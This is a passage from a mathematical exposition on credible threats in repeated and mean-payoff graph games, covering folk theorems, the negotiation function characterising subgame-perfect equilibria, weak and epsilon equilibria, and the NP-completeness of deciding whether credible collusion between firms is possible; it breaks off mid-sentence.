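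Threatening the punishers creates a chain of punishments, each enforcing the one before. Fudenberg and Maskin describe a game in which these punishments must become more and more severe. Suppose the plan in their game pays each agent 0.5 per period, and departing from it brings a one-off gain of 1. During a punishment, the victim earns 0 and the punisher earns −2, so compared with the plan, the victim loses 0.5 per period and the punisher loses 2.5. If the victim is to lose 1 in total, the punisher must lose 5. The punisher will go through with this only if the other agent is ready to impose a loss of about 5 for refusing, and that agent would lose 25 by doing so. The next punishment must then make its victim lose 25, the one after that 125, and so on.

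Under the overtaking criterion, this is possible because punishments can last as long as necessary. Discounting limits the total loss a punishment can impose. If $\delta = 0.99$, even a permanent punishment imposes a loss of only $0.5/(1-0.99) = 50$. The agents then can't impose the loss of 125 needed to enforce the punishment of 25, so the whole chain of threats fails. A higher $\delta$ raises the limit, but the required losses always exceed it eventually.

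Theorists found several ways around this problem. James Friedman's was to threaten a return to an equilibrium of the one-shot game. Agents need no extra incentive to carry out this threat, because each is then playing a best reply. The threat can sustain any plan that gives every agent a higher payoff than the one-shot equilibrium, provided the agents are patient enough. The grim trigger is an example of this approach. Dilip Abreu showed that punishments don't need to depend on the details of a departure. Whenever an agent departs from the plan, the agents can switch to the SPE that is worst for that agent. These punishments can sustain anything that a discounted SPE in pure strategies can sustain.

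For two players, Fudenberg and Maskin have both sides punish each other at once. After any departure, each holds down the other's payoff for a fixed number of periods, and they start again from the beginning if either stops early. The only way back to the plan is to sit through the punishment. Suppose two firms lose 1 each per period when both sell below cost, and can otherwise share a plan worth 0.5 per period to each. With $\delta = 0.99$, a price war of $m$ periods followed by the plan is worth

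$$-(1-0.99^m)+0.5\times 0.99^m$$

to each firm. For $m=40$ this is about 0.003, so a firm would rather finish the war than stop, earn nothing for the moment and start it again. For $m=41$ it is about −0.007, and the firm would stop. With long-run averages, a price war of any finite length would have been credible.

This method can sustain any feasible pair of payoffs above the adversarial values if $\delta$ is close enough to one. Unlike the growing punishments, it cannot hold firm B's payoff to exactly zero. B can earn something now by cutting its price, and no later punishment can push its payoff from then on below zero. Holding B to zero is credible only if the firms do not discount at all.

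With three or more players, they may not all be able to punish one another simultaneously. Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem for this case instead relies on rewarding those who carry out a punishment with a slightly higher payoff afterwards. This works only if the players' interests are different enough. In Fudenberg and Maskin's counterexample, three players always receive identical payoffs, so rewarding the punishers would also reward the offender. Each player's adversarial value is zero, but with any discount factor below one, no SPE gives any of them less than 1/4.

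Another drawback of discounting is that strategies may be in equilibrium at one discount factor and not at another. *Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (2025) therefore studies strategies that remain optimal at all sufficiently high discount factors. It proves a folk theorem for these as well, though the least that each agent must receive can be higher than its usual adversarial value. The grim trigger in the running example meets this requirement, since it is subgame-perfect for every $\delta$ from one half upwards. It is also subgame-perfect with long-run averages, so the case for it does not depend on how we idealise patience.

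### Punishments that must keep growing

Brice and colleagues use a two-vertex game to show how much memory a credible threat can require. Agent 1 owns vertex $a$ and agent 2 owns vertex $b$. The owner of the current vertex either takes a loop to stay there or crosses to the other vertex.

| Move | Who chooses it | Reward to agent 1 | Reward to agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at $a$ | Agent 1 | 0 | 1 |
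| Cross from $a$ to $b$ | Agent 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Stay at $b$ | Agent 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Cross from $b$ to $a$ | Agent 2 | 2 | 2 |

If both agents always cross, each earns 2 per step, and they need no threat because neither could earn more. Threats matter here only for sustaining worse outcomes. Each agent's adversarial value is 1, because an agent that crosses whenever it can earns at least 1, and the other can hold it to 1 by staying put forever. According to Brice and colleagues, a play is the outcome of an SPE exactly when it gives both agents at least 1.

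In one plan that gives each agent an average of exactly 1, the agents repeat a cycle of six moves. Agent 1 stays twice and crosses, then agent 2 stays twice and crosses. Agent 1 earns 0, 0, 2, 1, 1 and 2, and agent 2 earns the same amounts in a different order. Each agent would earn more by skipping its own two stays if the other did not react. For example, if agent 1 always crossed at once, it would earn 2, 1, 1 and 2, an average of 1.5.

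Agent 2 can punish this by staying at $b$. If it stayed there forever, agent 1 would average exactly 1 and gain nothing. But agent 2 would then earn 0 forever when it could guarantee itself at least 1 by crossing, so this threat is not credible.

Suppose instead that agent 2 stays for $n$ loops, crosses back and returns to the plan. If agent 1 crosses at once every time it reaches $a$, it earns 2 for crossing, 1 for each of the $n$ loops and 2 when agent 2 crosses back. Its average is

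$$\frac{2+n+2}{n+2}=1+\frac{2}{n+2}.$$

With $n = 198$, this is 1.01. A longer punishment reduces the gain, but no fixed length removes it.

The punishments must therefore grow. For example, agent 2 could stay for 100 loops after agent 1's first departure, 200 after its second, and $100k$ after its $k$-th. If agent 1 departs every time, its average after $K$ departures and punishments exceeds 1 by

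$$\frac{2K}{50K(K+1)+2K}=\frac{1}{25K+26},$$

which tends to zero. Brice and colleagues describe a similar rule, in which the punisher loops until the other agent's average is very close to 1 and both then go back to the plan. Each punishment is finite, so it leaves the punisher's long-run average unchanged.

No strategy with finite memory for agent 2 can be part of an SPE that holds agent 1 to exactly 1. A *finite-memory strategy* bases each move on one of finitely many internal states instead of the whole history. Suppose agent 2's strategy has $N$ states. While agent 2 stays at $b$, the strategy receives the same input at every step, so it must repeat a state after at most $N$ steps. Agent 2 therefore either crosses within $N$ loops or never crosses. We have seen that never crossing is not credible. If agent 2 always crosses within $N$ loops, agent 1 can average at least $1 + 2/(N+2)$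 by crossing whenever possible.

The infinite memory that the growing punishments require is only a counter with no upper limit, and a computer can count to a million with twenty bits. The agents don't need infinite memory if we relax the goal slightly and let them repeat a finite cycle that gives each of them a little more than 1. A sufficiently long punishment of fixed length then deters every departure.

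They can even keep the plan with a reward of exactly 1, if we allow agents a small gain from deviating. An *epsilon-SPE* is a set of strategies from which no agent can gain more than epsilon by deviating, after any history. With punishments of 198 loops, the six-move plan is an epsilon-SPE for epsilon equal to 0.01. Exact enforcement thus needs unlimited memory in this game, while enforcement to within one per cent needs only a few hundred internal states. A program written for the purpose can easily have that many, but a learning agent that remembers only the last few moves has far fewer.

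## Exactly which outcomes credible threats can sustain

In games on graphs, requiring threats to be credible can rule out some Nash outcomes. The adversarial value is then too low a threshold, because it is calculated for opponents who would do anything to hurt an agent, and credible punishers would not go that far. Brice and colleagues replace it with a value that accounts for the punishers' own interests, which gives an exact test for which plays subgame-perfect equilibria can produce.

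### What each agent will accept

A *requirement* $\lambda$ labels each vertex $v$ with $\lambda(v)$, the lowest payoff that the owner of $v$ will accept once play reaches $v$. The label is $-\infty$ if the owner will accept any payoff and $+\infty$ if no payoff is enough. A play is *λ-consistent* if every agent's payoff is at least the label of each vertex it owns along the play. A long-run average does not depend on earlier moves, so an agent's payoff is the same from every vertex on the play, and only the highest of its labels there matters.

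Let $\lambda_1$ label every vertex with its adversarial value. By the folk theorem for graphs, the outcomes of Nash equilibria are exactly the $\lambda_1$-consistent plays. In the market of firms A and B, $\lambda_1$ is 1 at all four vertices, so the $\lambda_1$-consistent plays are those in which each firm averages at least 1.

Subgame-perfect equilibria may require some labels to be higher. If an agent's opponents would not carry out their worst threat, the agent can hold out for more than its adversarial value. It will then refuse to help carry out some punishments that it would have joined before, which may allow other agents to hold out for more too. We look for labels at which no agent can raise its demand any further.

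### Punishers with requirements of their own

Suppose every agent except agent $i$ wants to hold down agent $i$'s payoff from vertex $v$ onwards. Their strategies are *λ-rational* if, after every history that these strategies allow, agent $i$ could make the rest of the play λ-consistent. So at every point, the punishers would get what they require if agent $i$ cooperated from there on.

The condition allows punishers to get less than they require while agent $i$ keeps deviating, but it excludes punishments that would leave any agent short even if $i$ stopped. For example, a firm might respond to each price cut by selling below cost for longer than it did the time before. It loses money as long as its rival keeps cutting prices, but its strategy can still be λ-rational because its average profit would recover if the rival stopped.

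The *negotiation function* turns one requirement into another. If agent $i$ owns vertex $v$,

$$\mathrm{nego}(\lambda)(v)\;=\;\inf_{\bar\sigma_{-i}\ \lambda\text{-rational from } v}\ \ \sup_{\sigma_i}\ \ \mu_i(\bar\sigma_{-i},\sigma_i).$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is a strategy for agent $i$, $\bar\sigma_{-i}$ is a combination of strategies for the other agents, and $\mu_i$ is agent $i$'s mean payoff. The supremum is the best that agent $i$ can do against particular punishers, and the infimum is taken over λ-rational punishers to find the harshest punishment. If there are no λ-rational punishers, the value is $+\infty$ by convention. The adversarial value is defined the same way, except that its infimum runs over all possible strategies.

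The function never lowers a label, because any λ-rational punishment from $v$ leaves agent $i$ a λ-consistent way to continue that gives it at least $\lambda(v)$. The function is also monotone, meaning that higher input labels never produce lower output labels, since agents who demand more will agree to fewer punishments.

We can start from the requirement $\lambda_0$ that is $-\infty$ everywhere. All strategies are $\lambda_0$-rational, so $\mathrm{nego}(\lambda_0)$ is $\lambda_1$, the adversarial values. Applying $\mathrm{nego}$ to $\lambda_1$ removes the threats that would leave an agent with less than its own adversarial value. Each further application removes any threats that the new labels make unacceptable.

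For small games, it helps to view each application as a contest between Prover and Challenger. Prover acts for the punishers and proposes a λ-consistent play starting from $v$. Challenger acts for agent $i$ and either accepts the play or changes one of agent $i$'s moves along it. After a change, Prover must propose a new λ-consistent play from wherever that move leads. Challenger may make any number of changes, even infinitely many. Prover tries to minimize agent $i$'s payoff and Challenger tries to maximize it, and the payoff when both play optimally is $\mathrm{nego}(\lambda)(v)$.

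### An empty threat

*The Weak Negotiation Function* (Brice, 2026) illustrates the method with a three-vertex game. At $a$, agent 1 can stay or move to $b$. At $b$, agent 2 can stay or move to $c$, where play remains forever. Both agents earn 1 per step at $c$ and nothing before that.

The agents have no conflict of interest here, since both want to reach $c$. Even so, agent 1 stays at $a$ forever in one Nash equilibrium, because agent 2 plans to stay at $b$ forever if play gets there. Agent 1 would earn nothing by moving, so it has no reason to. The negotiation function removes this outcome in two steps:

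| Requirement | At $a$ (agent 1) | At $b$ (agent 2) | At $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda_0$ | $-\infty$ | $-\infty$ | $-\infty$ |
| $\lambda_1$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $\lambda_2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A hostile agent 2 could hold agent 1 to 0 by staying at $b$, so agent 1's adversarial value at $a$ is 0. But agent 2 can secure 1 for itself from $b$, while staying there forever gives it 0 whatever agent 1 does, so the threat is not $\lambda_1$-rational. Any $\lambda_1$-rational strategy eventually takes agent 2 to $c$, so agent 1 can get 1 by leaving $a$. Another application leaves these values unchanged. Staying at $a$ forever is $\lambda_1$-consistent but not $\lambda_2$-consistent, so it is a Nash outcome that no credible threat can sustain.

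Unlike the punishers with the growing punishments, agent 2 cannot make its threat work by making it temporary. If it stays at $b$ for a million steps and then moves to $c$, both agents still average 1, so the delay does not hurt agent 1. Only a permanent refusal would hurt agent 1, and it would also hurt agent 2.

### The theorem and its proof

A requirement is a *fixed point* of the negotiation function if $\mathrm{nego}(\lambda)=\lambda$. Brice and colleagues prove that a play in a mean-payoff game is the outcome of some SPE exactly when it is λ-consistent for some fixed point $\lambda$.

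The function is monotone, so by Tarski's fixed-point theorem it has a least fixed point, $\lambda^*$, whose labels are no higher than those of any other. Lower labels are easier to satisfy, so a play consistent with any fixed point is also consistent with $\lambda^*$. Brice and colleagues first stated their theorem in terms of $\lambda^*$ alone. The existence of a fixed point does not guarantee an equilibrium, because labelling every vertex $+\infty$ always gives a fixed point, and no play is consistent with it.

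One half of the proof constructs a fixed point from an SPE. For each vertex $v$, we define $\lambda(v)$ as the infimum of the payoffs that the equilibrium strategies give $v$'s owner after histories ending at $v$. By this choice of labels, the equilibrium continues with a λ-consistent play after every history, so the other agents' strategies are λ-rational. These strategies also hold $v$'s owner to the payoff it would get by following its own equilibrium strategy, since otherwise it would gain by deviating. We can choose histories after which this payoff is as close as we like to $\lambda(v)$, so $\mathrm{nego}(\lambda)(v)$ is at most $\lambda(v)$. The function $\mathrm{nego}$ never lowers a label, so the two are equal.

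The other half constructs an SPE from a fixed point $\lambda$ and a λ-consistent play. The agents follow the play until one of them, agent $i$, leaves it at some vertex $u$. The others then switch to the harshest λ-rational punishment from $u$. This holds agent $i$ to $\mathrm{nego}(\lambda)(u)=\lambda(u)$, and the original play gave it at least that much, so agent $i$ gains nothing by leaving. Because the punishment is λ-rational, it comes with a λ-consistent play that everyone follows if agent $i$ now cooperates. If a different agent leaves this new play, the others punish that agent in the same way.

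If agent $i$ deviates again while being punished, it may reach a vertex from which the others could hold its payoff even lower. They then need to switch to the harsher punishment, because otherwise agent $i$ might gain by abandoning a plan that had come to give it very little. Each switch lowers the limit on agent $i$'s payoff, and there are only as many possible limits as agent $i$ has vertices, so the punishers switch only finitely many times. Agent $i$'s long-run average therefore depends only on the last punishment.

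This construction assumes that a harshest λ-rational punishment exists, so that the punishers can reach the infimum in the formula, not just approach it. Brice and colleagues call this property *steady negotiation* and prove that all mean-payoff games have it. They also extend the theorem to epsilon-SPEs. The only change is that the negotiation function may raise each label by up to epsilon, so $\lambda$ does not have to be an exact fixed point.

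János Flesch and Arkadi Predtetchinski had already found much of this. Their 2017 paper, *A Characterization of Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium Plays in Borel Games of Perfect Information*, identifies the SPE outcomes by eliminating plays in successive rounds, each corresponding to one application of the negotiation function. Their full result covers games in which each agent has only finitely many possible payoffs, whereas long-run averages can take infinitely many values. For games with long-run average payoffs, they proved that every SPE outcome survives the elimination, but they showed only that each survivor is the outcome of an epsilon-SPE for every epsilon above zero. Brice and colleagues proved that each survivor is also an SPE outcome.

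They also analysed a round of elimination directly as a function, which was necessary because the rounds may never end. In one of their examples, two agents are in symmetrical positions, and whichever one is punishing the other has to mix two cycles. One cycle gives the victim 1 and the punisher 0, and the other gives both of them 2. A punisher that requires $r$ must use the second cycle for at least a share $r/2$ of the time, so its victim gets at least $1+r/2$. Each agent's label therefore raises the other's. Starting from 1, both labels go to 1.5, then 1.75, then 1.875, and approach 2 without ever reaching it, so an algorithm that simply repeated the function would run forever on this game.

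### Collusion between firms A and B survives

For firms A and B, the calculation stops at $\lambda_1$, where all four labels are 1. Firm B can punish A by always pricing low. This is $\lambda_1$-rational, because if A prices low too, both firms average 1 and every label is satisfied. It also holds A's average to 1. The function therefore leaves A's labels at 1, and by symmetry B's as well, so $\lambda_1$ is a fixed point.

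It is also the least one, because the function raises any labels below the adversarial values. The SPE outcomes are therefore exactly the plays in which both firms average at least 1. They include full collusion at (2, 2), as the grim trigger already showed.

If the firms can also sell below cost, the labelling that is 0 everywhere is a fixed point. Growing punishments can hold a firm to an average of 0, and they are λ-rational because, if the victim ever goes back to always pricing high, the punisher averages 3 and the victim 0, which satisfies all the labels. The credible outcomes therefore still include those in which both firms do worse than under competition.

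So credibility based on long-run averages remains weak under the theorem, because it requires only that punishers be indifferent to finite losses. The negotiation function rules out threats that fail even this requirement, such as agent 2's threat to stay at $b$.

### A game with no credible plan

Some mean-payoff games have no SPE at all. Brice and colleagues use an example with two agents who take turns deciding whether to stop:

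| Move | Who chooses it | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at $a$ | Agent 1 | Both earn 1 per step from then on |
| Go from $a$ to $b$ | Agent 1 | Agent 1 earns 0 and agent 2 earns 3 for this step |
| Stop at $b$ | Agent 2 | Both earn 2 per step from then on |
| Go from $b$ to $a$ | Agent 2 | Agent 1 earns 0 and agent 2 earns 3 for this step |

We could think of it as a price war that is ruinous for agent 1 and profitable for agent 2. Either can end it, but both are better off if agent 2 does. Agent 2 would like the war to go on forever, and will end it only because it fears that agent 1 will end it first.

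Suppose that some plan without randomisation were an epsilon-SPE, with epsilon below 1. We can rule it out in four steps.

1. The plan can never be to go back and forth forever, whatever has happened so far. Agent 1 would average 0, and it could get 1 by stopping at $a$.
2. Whenever play is at $b$, the plan must end with agent 2 stopping. If agent 1 were going to stop first, agent 2 would get 1, and it could get 2 by stopping immediately.
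3. Agent 1 must therefore never stop at $a$, after any history. Stopping pays it 1, and it would get 2 by going to $b$ and letting agent 2 stop.
4. But if agent 1 never stops, agent 2 can go back to $a$ every time and average 3, when the plan gives it only 2.

The last step contradicts the assumption that agent 2 has no profitable deviation. The negotiation function leads to the same conclusion, as the labels rise until no play can satisfy them:

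| Requirement | At $a$ (agent 1) | At $b$ (agent 2) | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda_1$ | 1 | 2 | Each can stop at once |
| $\lambda_2$ | 2 | 2 | Every $\lambda_1$-consistent play from $b$ ends with agent 2 stopping |
| $\lambda_3$ | 2 | 3 | Agent 1 no longer accepts 1, so it cannot threaten to stop |
| $\lambda_4$ | $+\infty$ | $+\infty$ | No play pays agent 1 at least 2 and agent 2 at least 3 |

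The game between firms A and B doesn't have this problem, because always pricing low is an SPE there. More generally, a market has at least one credible outcome whenever its one-shot game has an equilibrium that the firms can repeat. The game between agents 1 and 2 has no such equilibrium.

The deviating agent gains exactly 1 in each of the four steps, so the argument fails if epsilon is 1. An equilibrium then exists in which agent 1 always stops at $a$ and agent 2 always stops at $b$. Agent 1 could gain 1 by going to $b$ first, and agent 2 could gain nothing by deviating. So the smallest epsilon for which this game has an epsilon-SPE is 1, as long as the agents do not randomise.

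In *Rational Verification and Checking for Nash and Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Graph Games*, Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard (2023) wanted to check whether a system meets its specification whenever the agents around it behave rationally. If a game has no SPE, every statement about all its SPEs is true, including the statement that agent 1 earns a million in each of them. A system could therefore pass the check by making rational behaviour impossible. A regulator who wants to show that a market's credible equilibria all have low prices faces the same problem. To avoid it, Brice et al. propose considering the epsilon-SPEs for the smallest epsilon for which any exist, and they prove that every mean-payoff game has such a smallest value.

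This avoids the trap but may rule out few outcomes. In the stopping game, every possible play is the outcome of some 1-SPE. Even going back and forth forever qualifies, since agent 1 could gain only 1 by stopping. A tolerance of 1 is large when all the payoffs lie between 0 and 3.

### Why patience destroys the threat

The stopping game lacks an SPE only because the agents are infinitely patient. Brice notes that games with discounted sums always have one, and we can construct one for this game. Let $\delta=0.99$, and suppose the move that stops the game already gives the agents the reward they will receive afterwards. Agent 1 plans to stop at every 35th visit to $a$. Agent 2 plans to stop only at the visit to $b$ just before each of these.

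When agent 1 is due to stop, it could instead wait for agent 2's next planned stop, 69 moves later. Waiting is worth $2\times 0.99^{69}\approx 0.9997$, slightly less than the 1 it gets by stopping, so its threat is credible. At any other visit to $a$, agent 2's next stop is at most 67 moves away. Waiting is then worth at least $2\times 0.99^{67}\approx 1.02$, so agent 1 continues. Agent 2 gets 2 if it stops just before agent 1 would, but only $3-2\delta=1.02$ if it lets agent 1 stop, so it stops first. At its other visits to $b$, it prefers to keep earning 3 for a while.

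The more patient the agents are, the less often agent 1 can credibly threaten to stop. If $\delta$ is 0.999, the planned stops are almost 700 moves apart, and the gap grows without limit as $\delta$ approaches one. With long-run averages, waiting doesn't lower agent 1's payoff, so it would always rather wait for agent 2 and cannot credibly threaten to stop. Patience makes deviations easier to deter in the repeated games of the folk theorem, but here it also removes the punisher's reason to act.

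### Weak subgame-perfect equilibria

Agent 2's deviation in the stopping game is profitable only if it never ends. If agent 2 refuses to stop a thousand times and then stops, its average is still 2. A *weak SPE* requires only that, after every history, no agent can gain by deviating finitely many times. The stopping game has one, in which agent 1 always goes on and agent 2 always stops.

Bruyère, Le Roux and colleagues (2016) explain in *On the existence of weak subgame perfect equilibria* that checking for a weak SPE only requires considering single deviations. If an agent can gain by a finite series of deviations, the last one either is profitable by itself at the point where it occurs or can be dropped without making the agent worse off. Repeating this argument on the shortened series must eventually turn up a single profitable deviation. Sorin's shortcut for discounted games uses the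 same idea, but it also covers infinite series of deviations because discounting makes the distant future negligible. Weak SPEs and SPEs therefore coincide in discounted games.

In *The Weak Negotiation Function*, Brice defines a version of the negotiation function for weak SPEs. Agent $i$ again owns vertex $v$:

$$\mathrm{wnego}(\lambda)(v)\;=\;\max_{v\to w}\ \ \inf_{\substack{\lambda\text{-consistent}\\ \text{plays } \pi \text{ from } w}}\ \mu_i(\pi).$$

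Agent $i$ chooses an arrow from $v$ to some vertex $w$, and the others respond with whichever λ-consistent play from $w$ is worst for $i$. Agent $i$ cannot deviate again, so the formula uses only plays, not strategies for the punishers. In the contest, Challenger objects once and must then accept Prover's next proposal. Brice proves that the weak SPE outcomes are exactly the plays consistent with some fixed point of this simpler function.

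In the stopping game, the first two steps again give labels of 1 and 2, then 2 and 2. The third step no longer raises agent 2's label to 3, because Challenger can now object only once instead of forever. If agent 2 goes back to $a$, the others can respond with a play in which agent 1 returns to $b$ and agent 2 stops, which gives agent 2 a payoff of 2. The labels therefore stay at 2 and 2, and the play in which agent 2 stops at its first opportunity is consistent with them.

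Weak SPEs exist in every mean-payoff game. Bruyère and colleagues proved this for all games whose payoffs do not depend on any finite beginning of the play, and Brice's function gives a shorter proof for long-run averages. Each time we apply the function, every vertex points to a next vertex that is best for its owner, given the current labels. A pointer changes only if its target is no longer among the best. Brice shows that following the pointers always produces a play consistent with the current labels. A label can therefore never become infinite, because no consistent play could then pass through its vertex. Payoffs in a finite game are bounded, so the labels converge to finite values, and some play satisfies them.

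Weak SPEs are convenient because they are guaranteed to exist, but they don't help determine which prices a threat could sustain. In the market of firms A and B, every play is the outcome of a weak SPE, because the firms can return to the plan after any finite number of deviations without changing anyone's long-run average. Two firms that always price high and never punish anyone are in a weak SPE, and so are two firms whose averages are 3 and 0. When agents care about long-run averages and everyone else returns to the plan, a firm can profit only by deviating infinitely many times, so collusion has to deter the deviations that a weak SPE ignores.

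### Threats with a small probability

Randomising is another way to resolve the stopping game. Suppose agent 2 always stops at $b$, and agent 1 stops at $a$ with a small probability $p$ on each visit. If agent 2 never stopped, agent 1 would eventually stop and agent 2 would get 1 instead of 2, so agent 2 does best to stop straight away. Agent 1 expects $2-p$ when it is at $a$ and could get 2 by never stopping, so it can gain only $p$ by deviating.

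With $p=0.01$, this is an epsilon-SPE with epsilon = 0.01, compared with 1 for plans without randomisation. A tiny probability is enough because agent 2's profitable deviation lasts forever, which gives agent 1 unlimited chances to punish it. This method cannot bring epsilon to zero, because there is no threat if $p$ is zero, and agent 1 would rather not carry out the threat if $p$ is above zero. Brice points out that some games have no exact SPE even when agents may randomise.

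When Brice wrote, it was still unknown whether every mean-payoff game has a randomised epsilon-SPE for each epsilon above zero. Kuipers, Flesch and colleagues (2014), in *Subgame-perfection in recursive perfect information games, where each player controls one state*, conjecture a more general claim that also covers games with random moves. They prove it for games in which each agent controls exactly one vertex where play can continue, and nobody earns anything until play stops. Subtracting 3 from all of agent 2's payoffs puts the stopping game in this class without changing agent 2's incentives.

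*Subgame perfection in positive recursive games with perfect information* (2010) proves that an exact SPE without randomisation exists if payoffs are zero unless someone stops, no stopping payoff is negative and no move is random. The stopping game fails the second condition, because agent 2's payoffs for stopping are −2 and −1 after we subtract 3.

The two agents' payoffs also change in opposite directions when play never stops. Agent 1's payoff drops to 0, from at least 1 if play stops after a very long time. Agent 2's payoff jumps up to 3, from at most 2 if play ever stops. *Perfect-Information Games with Lower-Semicontinuous Payoffs* (Flesch et al., 2010) proves that epsilon-SPEs without randomisation exist for every epsilon above zero if no agent's payoff can jump up in this way. Flesch and Predtetchinski prove that they also exist if no agent's payoff can drop. The stopping game has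 one agent of each kind, so neither theorem covers it.

To prove the conjecture for mean-payoff games, Brice suggests using another variant of the negotiation function, in which punishers may threaten with very small probabilities, and an argument like the one that proves that weak SPEs exist.

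## Whether an algorithm can decide if credible collusion is possible

We found the credible outcomes for firms A and B by hand, but a larger market would need a computer. The computer would have to solve the *threshold problem*, also called the constrained existence problem. This is the problem of deciding whether a game, played from a given starting vertex, has an SPE in which each agent's payoff lies between a lower and an upper bound given for that agent.

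For example, can firms A and B both credibly average at least 1.9? We set each firm's lower bound to 1.9 and its upper bound to 3, since neither firm can earn more. The answer is yes, because two firms that play grim trigger average 2 each. If we raise the lower bounds to 2.1, the answer is no, because the firms never earn more than 4 in total in any period.

### Replacing iteration with equations

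One method is to apply the negotiation function repeatedly until the labels stop changing, then look for a play that satisfies both the labels and the bounds. This may never finish, as in the earlier game where the labels approach 2 without reaching it. If we stop early and no play within the bounds satisfies the current labels, the answer is no, because the labels never decrease. If some play does satisfy them, we can't conclude that the answer is yes, because a later round may still exclude that play.

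Brice and colleagues solved this problem in 2021 by working out a formula for the function. In the game where the labels approach 2, an agent's new label is $1+r/2$ if the other agent's label is $r$. Solving $r = 1 + r/2$ gives 2 directly, while iteration only gets closer to it.

Every mean-payoff game has a formula of this kind, because the negotiation function is piecewise linear. The possible requirements divide into finitely many regions, and within each region the new labels are linear functions of the old ones. To see why, suppose Prover proposes a play one arrow at a time. We can tell whether the play will satisfy the labels by remembering only which vertices it has visited since Challenger last objected. The contest therefore takes place on a finite graph, where Challenger has a best strategy that depends only on the current position.

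There are finitely many such strategies. Against each one, Prover looks for the mixture of cycles that gives the victim the lowest reward while meeting the labels' requirements for every agent. This is a linear program, meaning that it minimises a linear quantity under linear constraints, and its solution changes piecewise linearly as the labels change.

The algorithm builds the whole formula, solves it for the least fixed point and checks whether a suitable play exists. It always halts with the right answer, so the threshold problem is *decidable*, but its running time can be doubly exponential in the size of the game. A game with 30 vertices has about a billion possible sets of vertices to remember. If it also has 450 arrows, the graph for Prover and Challenger can have about 500 billion positions, and the number of Challenger's strategies is exponential in the number of positions.

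### A certificate for credible collusion

A year later, *The Complexity of SPEs in Mean-payoff Games* (Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard, 2022) gave a much better method and proved that the threshold problem is NP-complete. This means that every yes answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, and that the problem is at least as hard as any other problem with this property. Checking a certificate doesn't require computing the negotiation function's formula, because a play that is consistent with any fixed point of the function is the outcome of some SPE.

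The certificate begins with a fraction labelling each vertex, and it would be useless if these fractions had astronomically many digits. Brice and colleagues rule this out geometrically. The fixed points fill a finite collection of polyhedra in a high-dimensional space, and the least fixed point lies at a corner of one of them. The polyhedra may have enormously many faces, but each face has an equation with short coefficients. A corner depends only on the few faces that fix its position, so its coordinates are short too.

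Next, the certificate describes a play. It lists the vertices that the play visits, marks those it visits infinitely often, and states how the play mixes simple cycles among the marked vertices. From the mixture, a computer can work out each agent's average and compare it with the bounds and with the labels of all the visited vertices. A mixture never needs many cycles, since with $n$ agents any average that a mixture can produce needs at most $n+1$ of them. (Running averages can also swing forever, as in the plays that downward sealing accounts for. The certificate therefore contains one mixture for each agent, and an agent's payoff is the lowest average it gets from any of the mixtures.)

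The rest of the certificate shows that the labels are a fixed point. The negotiation function never lowers a label, so it is enough to show that the other agents can keep the payoff of each vertex's owner at or below its label without violating their own requirements. Such punishments can require infinite memory, as the growing loops do in the game with vertices $a$ and $b$, so a finite certificate cannot list them move by move.

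Brice and colleagues show that punishers can always use a simple template. They go to a particular cycle, repeat it some number of times and then continue with a play that satisfies the labels. Only the number of repetitions has to grow, and a fixed rule can determine it: after a history of $k$ moves, repeat the cycle $k^2$ times. Suppose the cycle is a single loop that pays the victim 1, and no move pays it more than 2. When the repetitions end, the victim's average is at most

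$$\frac{2k+k^2}{k+k^2}=1+\frac{1}{k+1}.$$

Each punishment is so much longer than everything before it that the victim's earlier gains barely affect its long-run average. A punishing strategy therefore needs only one template per vertex. To check the strategy, a computer builds a graph of the victim's possible deviations, which has about $3n^2$ vertices for a game with $n$ vertices. Standard algorithms can then quickly find any proposal or cycle of deviations that gives the victim more than its label.

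For the question of whether A and B can both average at least 1.9, the certificate is very small:

| Part of the certificate | Content |
|---|---|
| Labels | 1 at all four vertices |
| Vertices visited | A-high and B-high, both infinitely often |
| Mixture of cycles | Only the cycle between these two, which pays (2, 2) |
| Punishment | From any vertex, go to the cycle of low prices and stay there |

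### Why the problem is hard in general

To show that the threshold problem is hard, Brice and colleagues start from the satisfiability problem, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes a logical formula true. They turn the formula into a game with one player for each variable and a player called Solver. The game has an SPE that gives Solver an average reward of at least 1 exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

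Even deciding whether a game has any SPE is NP-hard. The proof uses the stopping game, where agent 1 can stop and give both agents a payoff of 1, and agent 2 can stop and give both a payoff of 2. Brice and colleagues replace agent 1's option to stop with an option to enter the formula game. In that game, agents 1 and 2 each earn 1 if Solver earns nothing, and nothing if Solver earns 1.

If the formula is not satisfiable, Solver gets nothing in every SPE of the formula game. Entering that game then gives agents 1 and 2 the same payoffs as stopping did, so the whole game still has no SPE. If the formula is satisfiable, the formula game has an SPE in which agent 1 gets nothing. Agent 1 then has no reason to enter, and going back and forth forever is an SPE of the whole game in which agent 2's average reward is 3.

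This construction needs one player for each variable, so it does not show that games between two firms are hard. Brice leaves open whether the problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* in the number of players, meaning that the running time is at most a polynomial in the size of the game multiplied by a factor, possibly huge, that depends only on the number of players. A partial answer exists for parity games, where each vertex has a numbered colour for each player, and a player wins if the lowest of their colours that recurs forever is even. Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard (2022) proved in *On the Complexity of SPEs in Parity Games* that the problem for these games is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of players and the number of colours together.

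### A duopoly with 15 prices

NP-completeness means that no algorithm is fast on every game, unless P = NP, but a particular market may still be easy to analyse. A turn-taking duopoly with 15 prices has only 30 vertices, one for each price that each firm might face, and 450 arrows. To check a punishing strategy in this market, a computer would search a graph with fewer than 3,000 vertices.

We don't need to look for a certificate here. Either firm can choose any price whenever it moves, so the firms can always return to their plan after a punishment. The argument behind the perfect folk theorem then works as it does in a repeated game, so every Nash outcome is also an SPE outcome. Each firm's adversarial value is the same at all its vertices, since its rival can bring about any of them.

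The threshold problem therefore reduces to finding the two adversarial values $v_A$ and $v_B$ and solving one linear program. Let $f_e$ be the share of time that play spends on arrow $e$, let $r_i(e)$ be firm $i$'s profit there, and let $x_i$ be the lower bound on its average profit. The firms can credibly reach these bounds exactly when some non-negative shares satisfy

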